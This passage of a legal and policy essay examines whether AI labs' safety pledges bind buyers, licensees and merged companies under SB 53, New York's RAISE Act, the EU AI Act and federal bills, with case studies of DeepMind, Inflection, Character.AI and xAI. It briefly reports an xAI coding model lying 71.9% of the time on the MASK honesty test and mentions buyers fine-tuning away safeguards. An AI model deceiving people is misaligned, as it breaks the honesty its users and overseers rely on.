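These laws still give Lab A's pledges some of the legal force they lacked. If Lab A is a large developer and its framework includes the release and testing pledges, breaking them is unlawful while they remain in it. The computing pledge may also count if Lab A includes it in the framework as a protocol for managing catastrophic risk. A promise made only in a blog post does not gain this legal force.

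SB 53 could also give a successor liability claim the public policy basis it would otherwise lack, as labour law did in Kenneth Baker's case. A court might then make B pay a penalty because Lab A breached its framework before the sale, but the penalty wouldn't oblige B to follow the framework afterwards.

Employees may be the first to notice a breach. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation to the attorney general, and it forbids developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. A new owner therefore couldn't have Lab A make its safety team sign away the right to report.

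### Rewriting the framework after a purchase

Suppose B buys all of Lab A's shares on 1 March, and the directors B appoints delete the release pledge the next day. Under both statutes, Lab A has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. No official has to approve the justification, and neither statute sets a standard for it.

Lab A could even release the model before the public sees the new framework. By release, it would have to publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It must also not mislead anyone about its compliance in the meantime, so leaving the old framework on its website would be risky. B can still drop the pledge, but the rule makes it hard to do so quietly, which may matter to customers and journalists.

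SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If Lab A agreed to license its model to the Pentagon on terms that the lab's own framework forbids, it could argue that the contract prevails.

### Whether a buyer of weights is a developer

Both states define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations.

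If B has never trained such a model and buys Lab A's finished weights, B doesn't fit this definition on an ordinary reading. It could release the model without a framework or a transparency report, and it wouldn't have to report a serious incident. If Lab A then dissolved, no company would have a developer's duties for that model in either state.

Further training by B might not change this. Say Lab A used 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train the model, and B uses another 10²⁴ to remove its safeguards. The model is still a frontier model, because the statutes count the original training as well as later changes. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and B has used only a hundredth of the threshold. An attorney general could argue that the total includes Lab A's training, so B meets the threshold by adding to it. The wording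 allows that argument, but a court deciding whether to impose a penalty would probably prefer the narrower reading. The same reasoning applies to D, a licensee that fine-tunes the model.

The gap matters less if B is another leading lab, because B is then already a frontier developer. If it is a large one, it must apply its own framework to its frontier models, which would naturally include one it has bought, though that framework may be weaker than Lab A's. A true merger probably closes the gap too, since the surviving company takes over Lab A's obligations, although neither statute mentions mergers. The buyer most likely to escape these duties is something like an investment fund that buys the weights at a bankruptcy auction.

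The statutes do more to regulate Lab A as the seller. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which seems to include selling or licensing the weights to a single company. Lab A might therefore have to publish a transparency report by the time it hands an unreleased model to B, even if the sale isn't a "release" under its own pledge. The definition excludes making a model available mainly so that it can be developed or evaluated, and a buyer that planned to train the model further might try to rely on that exception.

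### A small lab with a large owner

Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, and only they face the penalties described above. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner.

Suppose Lab A has trained a frontier model and has annual revenue of $60 million. Its status would depend on who controls it:

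| Ownership of Lab A | Revenue counted | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $60 million | No |
| C, with revenue of $3 billion, buys 20% but gains no control | $60 million | No |
| B, with revenue of $3 billion, buys all the shares | $3.06 billion | Yes |
| Lab A merges with a company that has revenue of $450 million | $510 million | Yes |
| B later sells Lab A to its managers | $60 million | No |

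B's purchase would therefore give Lab A a new legal duty to publish a framework and comply with it. If Lab A's pledges had been purely voluntary, they could become more enforceable after the sale, provided B kept them in the framework. A sale back to the managers would remove the legal duty.

When the duty starts is less clear. If B buys Lab A in March 2027, the test uses revenue from 2026, when the two companies had no connection. If it adds up the 2026 revenue of Lab A's current affiliates, Lab A counts as large immediately. If it includes only companies that were affiliates during 2026, Lab A has until at least January 2028, which is enough time to release a frontier model and replace it with another.

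If B buys only the weights and isn't already a frontier developer, it could fall outside the definition however high its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to.

### The clause that New York removed

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that included a rule for buyers of model weights. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces that version as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It regulated "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer. An earlier draft of the bill had the same clause.

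B would have been bound whether or not it knew about Lab A's pledges, and its duties would have been heavier than under the present law. It would have needed a written safety protocol, and it could not have deployed the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapons attack that killed a hundred people. This restriction is close to Lab A's release pledge, but it would have applied even if Lab A had never made one. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

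Lab A could have avoided the clause fairly easily by keeping a minor right, such as permission to use the model in its own research, or by giving B a long exclusive licence instead of selling. Either way, Lab A would have remained the large developer while B ran the model. It is also unclear what "full intellectual property rights" means for weights that copyright may not protect, although a court could have read the phrase as covering trade secret rights.

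According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment that made those changes on 27 March 2026. The 2025 text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so the clause on recipients seems to have been in force for eight days.

The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that has no such clause. The new article requires a large frontier developer to renew an ownership filing when a model changes owners, but it doesn't make the new owner a developer. The amendment also removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and a rule that treated some distilled models as frontier models. The new definitions follow California's almost word for word, so lawmakers may have dropped the clause to make the two laws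 match rather than because they objected to it.

California could consider a similar clause under SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier developer. A better version than New York's would cover anyone who acquires control of the weights, including a company with an exclusive licence.

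### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not anyone promised to.

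This definition includes selling under one's own name, so B comes closer to meeting it than the American ones. But B didn't develop the model or have Lab A develop it for B, so it is unclear from the wording whether B becomes the provider. European regulators would have good reason to read the definition broadly, because otherwise B could release an unpublished model without anyone being clearly responsible for it.

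The Act explicitly makes a company the provider of someone else's high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, if the company puts its name on the system or substantially modifies it. The rule doesn't extend to general-purpose models as such.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Lab A used 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, so D would have to use more than 10²⁶ to become a provider. If D removed the safeguards with 10²⁴ calculations, it would use only a three-hundredth of the original computing. So in Europe, as in the United States, someone can make a model much more dangerous without doing enough training to take on a developer's duties.

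The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and signing it gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. If B buys Lab A's shares, Lab A remains the same company and presumably the same signatory. If B buys only the weights, B would have to sign the code itself or show compliance by other means. xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter in 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Whichever company now counts as the signatory, the provider of the Grok models in the EU has the same duties under the Act.

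Less of the original protection would therefore be lost if a buyer left the code than if it abandoned a purely voluntary American pledge. Fines can also reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in California and New York. A company with turnover of €3 billion could be fined up to €90 million.

### The federal bills

Federal drafters began with the states' approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft Great American AI Act largely matched the state laws' definition of a large frontier developer. The original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defined a frontier developer as an entity that had trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

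That version would have made it clearer when a small lab with a new owner takes on extra duties. A developer would be large if it and its affiliates had, over the previous 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. The test would apply on the first day of each month. Suppose Lab A had spent $400 million on AI development and Company B had spent $700 million, and B bought Lab A on 10 March. If the law had already been in force for a year, Lab A would become a large developer on 1 April and have 90 days to publish a framework.

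According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a frontier developer's use or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day. But the order would apply to a frontier developer, so a fund that had bought the weights without ever training a model might fall outside even this power.

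The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and auditing. It targeted laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so Congress could have replaced them with a federal law that had the same gap for buyers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three main proposals as of early December: Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The paper describes duties on AI companies and developers but doesn't mention any rule for a company that buys or licenses a finished model, so it is uncertain whether the bills would bind B or D.

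The MONITOR Act could do the most to make a buyer's history irrelevant, because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. If that rule applied to every release, B would need approval even if it had trained nothing, and D would need it for a substantially altered version. If only the original developer had to apply, the bill would leave the same gap as the state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would make models meet government safety standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies to test them before use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. After an asset sale, the injured person would need to know whether "developer" meant Lab A, which trained the model, or B, which was running it when the harm occurred. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to take effect, by which time a model sold today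 might be obsolete. Its sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November, so they could add a clause like the one New York removed.

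## Did buyers lack notice? What happened to pledges in AI deals

Four of the best-known AI deals give little support to the idea that pledges disappear because the company taking over a lab or its technology did not know about them. Lack of notice does matter in land law, where someone who pays for a field without notice of a covenant can often ignore it. But Google had negotiated DeepMind's promises when it bought the lab in 2014, and Microsoft had signed the same promises as Inflection before their 2024 deal. Google had previously employed the founders of Character.AI, with which it also made a deal in 2024, and the same person controlled both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI in 2026. Four deals are a small sample, though, and they are well known because large companies with good lawyers made them.

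### How often companies miss their pledges without a deal

A pledge that goes unmet after a takeover might have gone unmet anyway. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available baseline. It covers the 15 companies that joined the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

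The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the asset a buyer would most want. Wang and colleagues give the average score for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which scores zero in their text and 100% in their table. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that satisfied any part of the commitment.

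A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some scores are also too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. The results therefore measure what companies could publicly show rather than what they did. Still, on average these companies could show only about half of what they had promised, even though nearly all of them had stayed under the same control.

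Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* offers more direct evidence, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have safeguards against acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Two outside analysts who read the text found it unambiguous.

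The same month, Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first pointed to the older model's evaluations and later said that Google had run additional ones. Anthropic also rewrote its policy that February. None of the three companies had been acquired, and each had written its own rules.

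### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up that aimed to build AI with general human abilities, for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, as saying that the purchase agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of any "technology coming out of DeepMind". Press reports at the time said Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board. Google has never publicly named the board's members, and neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders know its terms mainly from what people involved have said.

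The founders later sought stronger protection. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, possibly one like a non-profit's, so that a single company would not control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. Hassabis told a biographer that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning without relying on anyone's good faith. He decided instead to build trust inside Google and stay involved when safety questions came up.

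Some of the promises about weapons were public by then. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision. That year Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. The applications they ruled out included technologies mainly intended to injure people and surveillance that breaks international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics.

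Google removed those exclusions on 4 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said "Our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits of a military use would have to substantially outweigh the risks. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, the interviewer reminded him of the 2014 contract and asked whether he had compromised. He said he didn't think so, and that the world had become much more dangerous.

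In 2026 Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that lets the military use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. The contract has no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned, had sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Turner was a campaigner on one side of this argument, and his account of the contract's terms is second-hand because the contract is classified.

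Google had notice of the 2014 terms because it agreed to them, but the people who wanted to hold it to its promises lacked notice. The public has never seen the purchase agreement, and Turner learned of the Pentagon contract from a group chat because Google hadn't announced it to staff. Similarly, in the General Motors case, nobody had told the owners of faulty cars about the sale that threatened their claims.

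Enforcement failed at DeepMind. After the purchase, Google owned the company it had made the promise to, and a subsidiary doesn't sue its parent unless the parent allows it. The former shareholders might have had a contractual right to complain, but early investors had earned a return of 5,000% and had little reason to, and Hassabis worked for Google. Nobody has reported that the agreement gave any outsider a right to enforce it. Without such a right, Google could change the terms with the consent of people it employed or had already paid. Google could change the 2018 principles even more easily, because it had written them alone.

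Google might also deny that it broke the 2014 promise. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and the combined unit builds Gemini. If the agreement covers only technology "coming out of DeepMind", someone would have to decide how much of Gemini counts. A promise attached to a research group is hard to trace once the buyer mixes that group with its own staff, just as a restriction on a model's weights is hard to trace once someone merges them with another model's.

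Hassabis's influence also depended on his job. On 5 August 2026 he gave up the title of DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, according to Fortune (2026), while several senior researchers announced that they were leaving. He may still have a say on safety, but Google has no known duty to give his successor, or anyone else, the same influence.

### How a licence-and-hire deal leaves the pledge behind

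A large company can get a start-up's people and technology without buying the start-up, through a licence-and-hire deal. It pays for a licence to the start-up's models, usually non-exclusive, and offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants. The start-up agrees not to sue over the hiring. The fee lets the start-up pay its investors much as a sale would have done, and the start-up keeps its name, remaining staff and original contracts.

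The large company doesn't become the start-up's successor on any of the usual grounds, and it assumes only the obligations listed in the licence. Suppose the start-up, Lab A, had promised outside testing before each release, and the team that arranged the tests left for the large company, B. Lab A would still be bound by the promise, but B would train the next model with Lab A's former team.

**Inflection**, the maker of the chatbot Pi, was one of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI tools to companies.

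Microsoft had full notice of Inflection's commitments, because it had agreed to the same text on the same day. Suleyman had represented Inflection at the White House. Microsoft's own commitments would cover any new model it built with Inflection's former staff, provided the model was powerful enough to be in scope. The public would have lost more if the team had gone to a company that had made no such commitments.

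Inflection kept making promises after its team left. Wang and colleagues list it among the 16 companies that joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after the deal. That summer, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories of the White House commitments how they had kept them, and only Inflection didn't respond. At the end of 2024 it scored 36.7%, compared with Microsoft's 73.3%.

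| White House commitment | Inflection | Microsoft | Average of the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking its own models to find flaws | 0% | 33% | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 25% | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 0% | 67% | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Reporting on models publicly | 43% | 71% | 64% |
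| Researching risks to society | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 0% | 67% | 35% |

The deal may not explain Inflection's low score. The other six original signatories all scored at least 66.7%, but they were also much larger or better funded, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Adobe, which had been through no such deal, got the same total as Inflection. The study also took only one measurement, nine months after the team left, so it can't show whether Inflection had been doing better before. Inflection was one of only two companies to earn the point for giving its trust and safety team real resources or authority.

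The wording of the commitments may have done as much damage as the loss of staff. The July 2023 text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means the frontier at the time of each release, a company that has lost its research team may never build a model that qualifies, leaving its pledge in force with nothing to apply to. The September text avoided that problem by comparing each new model with the best one the same company had already produced.

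Competition authorities have been willing to look past the form of these deals. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of almost all of Inflection's team and its licence to use what the team had built could together count as a merger under British law, though it cleared the deal. The decision concerned competition and did not transfer any of Inflection's promises to Microsoft, but it undermines the argument that nothing changes hands in such a deal.

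### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed conversational AI at Google and left in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired them, along with about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's models. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion.

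The company had not joined the White House or Seoul commitments, so the deal had no frontier pledge to weaken. Its safety promises were mostly in its terms of service and public statements about its app, such as its rules on sexual content and self-harm. The case is useful because it tested whether someone hurt by the start-up's product could hold liable the large company that had licensed its technology.

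In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. Google replied that it was a separate company from Character.AI and had not designed or managed the app. That would have been a strong answer if Garcia could rely only on successor liability, because Character.AI still existed and her son had died six months before the deal.

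But in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims against Google for its own conduct. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied technology that went into the app, which could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. She also alleged that Google knew about the dangers and helped anyway, which could amount to aiding and abetting. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. That ruling may help people suing over other AI products, though one trial judge's early decision doesn't bind other courts.

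The aiding claim required Google to have known about the danger, but not about what Character.AI had promised its users. The court didn't decide whether either set of allegations was true, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A person harmed by Lab A's model might use the same approach against a licensee that had helped to build it. The approach would be less useful to T, the charity with a deed, because a broken promise to test a model causes no injury until something goes wrong.

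In late 2025, more than a year after the deal, Character.AI adopted its strictest safety rule, which stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company was still able to add protections after losing its founders. Pending lawsuits and questions from regulators probably had more to do with the change than anything the company had promised earlier.

### xAI and SpaceX

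xAI broke its own safety framework well before anyone bought it. The company had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, which called for a published framework by February 2025. It produced a draft that month consisting largely of placeholders, and Gallagher dates the more complete version to August, six months late. The August version contained an unusually definite rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to say things it doesn't believe.

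A week later xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, pointed out the breach, and The Information then reported it. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that dishonesty may matter more in a coding agent because it acts with less supervision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit.

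SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI in early February 2026, creating a company worth about $1.25 trillion, according to The D&O Diary, a publication on directors' legal liability. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX could hardly claim not to know about xAI's framework or how well xAI had followed it. xAI had given up its benefit corporation status before the purchase. Afterwards, it reorganised its management and several co-founders left, leaving only about half of the original 12.

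The D&O Diary warns SpaceX's insurers that buying xAI makes its lawsuits and regulatory problems the responsibility of SpaceX's board. xAI's safety framework would have belonged on that list only if someone could sue over it, and before 2026 it wasn't clear that anyone could. California's SB 53 partly changed that a month before the purchase closed, and the state now counts SpaceX's revenue when deciding whether xAI is a large developer. The purchase therefore made it harder for xAI to avoid having a framework, but left it free to rewrite the contents. Nobody seems to have compared the framework before and after the purchase, so the purchase's effect on xAI's safeguards is unclear.

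Outsiders have a different notice problem because they cannot easily tell which company has promised what. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names xAI as a party to the September accord, but the December deadlines list SpaceX. Other agreements since the purchase vary in the same way. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to its models for testing, while South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX* lists SpaceX as one of eight companies supplying the military.

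The difference could matter if Musk reorganised the group, for example by moving the Grok models into a new SpaceX subsidiary. The testing promise would cover the subsidiary if SpaceX made it for the whole group, but if only xAI made it, the government might have to ask the subsidiary for a new one, even though Musk would already know about the original.

### Buyers who may really not know

Lack of notice is a more plausible problem for people far from the original developer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may be the fifth or sixth person to have changed it, and anyone before them could have left out the licence. If nine in ten people keep the licence attached when they pass a model on, only about 59% of copies will still have it after five transfers. The real rate is unknown, and it probably differs between careful companies and hobbyists.

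Lack of notice matters legally for these remote sublicensees, because they can't agree to a licence they have never seen. But they mostly hold models that developers chose to publish. If a developer promised to keep a dangerous model private, that promise has already failed once strangers are sharing copies.

A buyer at an insolvency auction may have only a few weeks to examine the weights, and the employees who understood the safety framework may have left. The bankrupt company lists its contracts and debts for the court, but a pledge in a blog post is neither, so the lawyers preparing the sale have no obvious reason to mention it. An investment fund that had never built a model might not think to ask. But telling the fund about the pledge would often change nothing, because a bankruptcy sale can free the buyer even from a pledge that somebody had a right to enforce.

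People who buy second-hand shares in a private lab are often even less informed. Early employees may sell their shares through a broker to an investment vehicle, which then sells interests in itself to dozens of people who never see the lab's charter or framework. This usually doesn't weaken a pledge, because the charter applies to shareholders whether or not they read it. The exception is a restriction on who can own the shares. If the share certificate omits the restriction, it may not bind a buyer who didn't know about it.

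The three groups therefore need different treatment. Better labelling could help with sublicensees, if the licence would otherwise be enforceable. Notifying bidders at an auction is useful mainly when someone like T also has a right that the judge must consider. For shares, the law already specifies where to put the warning.

### Evidence that could settle the question

A proper test would begin with a list of deals chosen without knowing how they turned out. The list should include small purchases, licences and bankruptcy sales as well as widely reported deals. For each deal, researchers would record the pledges in force when the parties signed, who could enforce them and whether the promisor could change them. They would also look for evidence of what the buyer knew, such as the documents the seller disclosed, the questions the buyer asked, and any clause in which the buyer accepted or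 refused the pledges.

The researchers would also need to measure compliance before and after each deal. Wang and colleagues published their scores and search tools, so another team could rescore the same companies and add others. Suppose scores fell from 60% to 40% over two years at companies that changed hands, and from 60% to 55% at similar companies that did not. The deals would then account for roughly 15 points of the fall, if nothing else separated the two groups. To test whether lack of notice was the cause, the researchers would have to compare buyers that knew about the pledges with buyers that did not. If both groups dropped the pledges equally often, telling more buyers about them would achieve little.

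Public scores alone would be poor evidence, because a new owner may publish less about its safety work without doing less of it. Researchers would also need evidence from inside the companies, such as test records or interviews with safety staff who worked under both owners.

Researchers could most easily start with bankruptcy sales, because the court file usually contains the purchase agreement and any objections to it. For open-weight models, they could trace a random sample of modified versions back to the original, check whether the licence was still attached, and ask the uploaders what terms they thought applied. Private purchases would be much harder to study, because the parties rarely publish their agreements and a buyer that ignored a pledge has an incentive to say it never heard of it. Competition authorities already collect these agreements and internal documents when they review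 large mergers, so they could count how often safety pledges appear in them and publish the totals without naming the companies.

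## Registries and recorded commitments

If a public register of safety commitments existed, a fund bidding for Lab A's weights at an insolvency auction could check it in a few minutes. Buyers of American land already have registers to check. Contreras, in *Patent Pledges*, traces them to a law the Massachusetts Bay Colony passed in 1640, although recording deeds became common only in the nineteenth century.

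Someone who acquires a right in land takes the signed document to a county office, which copies, dates and indexes it. Every later buyer then has constructive notice of it, meaning the law treats them as knowing about it even if they never looked. This can be hard on a careless buyer, but a search costs much less than a lawsuit.

Under recording statutes, an unrecorded right still binds the person who granted it, but a later buyer may be able to ignore it. If T, the charity that holds Lab A's deed, didn't record the deed, T could still sue Lab A but might lose to the buyer, B.

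A recorded document usually gives notice only if a normal search would find it. Many county offices index documents by the names of the parties, so a buyer searches for the seller's name, then for the name of whoever sold to the seller, and so on. If one of Lab A's subsidiaries owned the weights but T recorded its deed under the parent company's name, B would search for the subsidiary and not find the deed. Many courts would treat B as having no constructive notice.

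### Race, notice and race-notice statutes

Suppose the recording rules for land applied to model weights. On 1 March, Lab A grants T an enforceable commitment that no holder of the weights will release them without stated safeguards. On 1 April, Lab A sells the weights at full price to B, which knows nothing about the commitment. T records the commitment on 5 April, and B records its purchase on 10 April. American states have three kinds of recording statute, and whether the commitment binds B depends on which kind applies.

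Under a **race** statute, whoever records first wins, regardless of what B knew. T recorded five days before B, so B has to keep the commitment. Only a few states, including North Carolina, have this rule for land sales.

Under a **notice** statute, a later buyer wins if it paid value and had no notice when it bought. On 1 April the register contained nothing about the commitment, so B takes the weights free of it. T's filing four days later makes no difference, and B would have won even without recording.

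A **race-notice** statute protects B only if B bought without notice and recorded before T. B didn't know about the commitment, but it recorded second, so T wins. Most states have either a notice or a race-notice statute.

Changing one or two facts can change the winner:

| Facts | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T records on 5 April, B on 10 April | T | B | T |
| T records on 20 March instead | T | T | T |
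| B records on 3 April instead | B | B | B |
| B records on 3 April, but knew of the commitment when it bought | B | T | T |

In the last case, a race statute lets B escape a promise it knew about if B registers first. The advantage of such a statute is that a court can decide the case by comparing two dates. Under the other statutes, someone may have to prove what B knew. That took a full hearing when the buyer of Golden State's soft-drink business denied knowing about Kenneth Baker.

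If B wins, the shelter rule usually gives the same protection to anyone who buys from B, even if they know about the commitment by then. Without this rule, B might struggle to resell what it had bought innocently. If a covenant stops binding a field, only that field is affected, but B could sell copies of the weights to any number of companies. T's delay of a few days could therefore free all those copies from the commitment.

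### Registers for loans, patents and copyrights

Land registers don't cover model weights, but Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs loans secured on most other kinds of property, has its own filing system. A bank that lends against a company's equipment or software files a financing statement, usually in the state where the borrower is incorporated. The statement names both parties and describes the property but omits the loan terms, so anyone who finds it has to ask for them. Between competing lenders, the first to file generally wins, even if it knew about another lender's unfiled loan. Filings normally lapse after five years unless the lender renews them.

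Article 9 deals with security interests, not promises as such, so T can't simply file a copy of Lab A's pledge. But a security interest can secure performance of an obligation as well as repayment of money, so Lab A could give T a security interest in the weights to back the release pledge, worded so that a release by any later holder counts as a default. If Lab A sold the weights to B without T's consent, the interest would normally follow them, and T could try to seize the weights after a default.

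No AI lab seems to have tried this, and it has weaknesses. If B has already published the weights, seizing its copy achieves little. An ordinary non-exclusive licensee such as D would take its licence free of T's interest, and Lab A's banks would want to rank ahead of T. In a bankruptcy, a judge might also value T's interest at almost nothing, as might happen with T's claim for damages.

The US Patent and Trademark Office records transfers of patents. Under section 261 of the Patent Act, a transfer is void against a later buyer who paid value and had no notice of it, unless the transfer is recorded before the later sale or within three months of its own date. Contreras compares section 261 to a notice statute, but the three-month allowance would reverse the result in Lab A's case. If T's commitment counted as a patent transfer, T would have until 1 June to record it. T would beat B by filing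 on 5 April, even though B could not have found the commitment on the day it bought.

Recording a copyright transfer gives everyone "constructive notice of the facts stated in the recorded document", provided that the document identifies the work and the owner has registered the work. The time allowed for recording a transfer signed in the United States is only one month. T would miss that deadline by four days but would still win because it recorded before B. However, copyright may not protect weights, in which case Lab A would have nothing to register.

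Safety pledges are more like patent licences than patent transfers, because an owner who grants a licence keeps the patent but limits what it can do with it. A licence survives the patent's sale even if nobody has recorded it, so companies have little reason to record one, and they may not want to reveal its terms. In *Rudenberg v. Clark* (1947), a court ordered the registration of certain patent licences. When Contreras inspected the records in 2014, nobody appeared to have ever recorded any of them. A register of safety commitments would probably stay empty too, unless somebody lost a right by not using it.

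### Contreras's database and the register he proposed

In 2013 Contreras, then at American University, started a public database of patent pledges made outside standards bodies. He told O'Connor in an interview for the blog Patent Progress that these pledges were "scattered across the web" in press releases, letters to regulators and other places. Contreras said the database opened with 62 pledges, and he invited the public to send in more. It passed 300 in 2020, after companies had offered patents and other rights to help with the Covid-19 response. The Petrie-Flom Center's *University of Copenhagen Assumes Stewardship of the Patent Pledge Database* (2025) describes the database's move to Denmark that year.

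Each entry gives the company's name, the date, the terms, the patents covered and a link to the original page. The team also keeps a PDF copy in case the company changes or removes the page. Within about three years, many pledges had disappeared from their original pages, but these copies preserved them.

Contreras gives an example of what can happen without a reliable copy of a pledge. In 2011 the Eco-Patent Commons, a group of companies that had pledged not to enforce some of their environmental patents, announced that Hitachi had pledged a patent on recycling parts. The announcement did not identify the patent. By mid-2012, neither Hitachi nor its patent appeared on the group's lists. The group's rules made pledges irrevocable, so Hitachi's promise may still be in force, but outsiders can no longer tell which patent it covers.

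AI frameworks have a similar weakness. New York doesn't require developers to keep old versions of their frameworks online. If Lab A rewrote its framework several times before selling a model, T might struggle to prove which text applied on the day of the sale.

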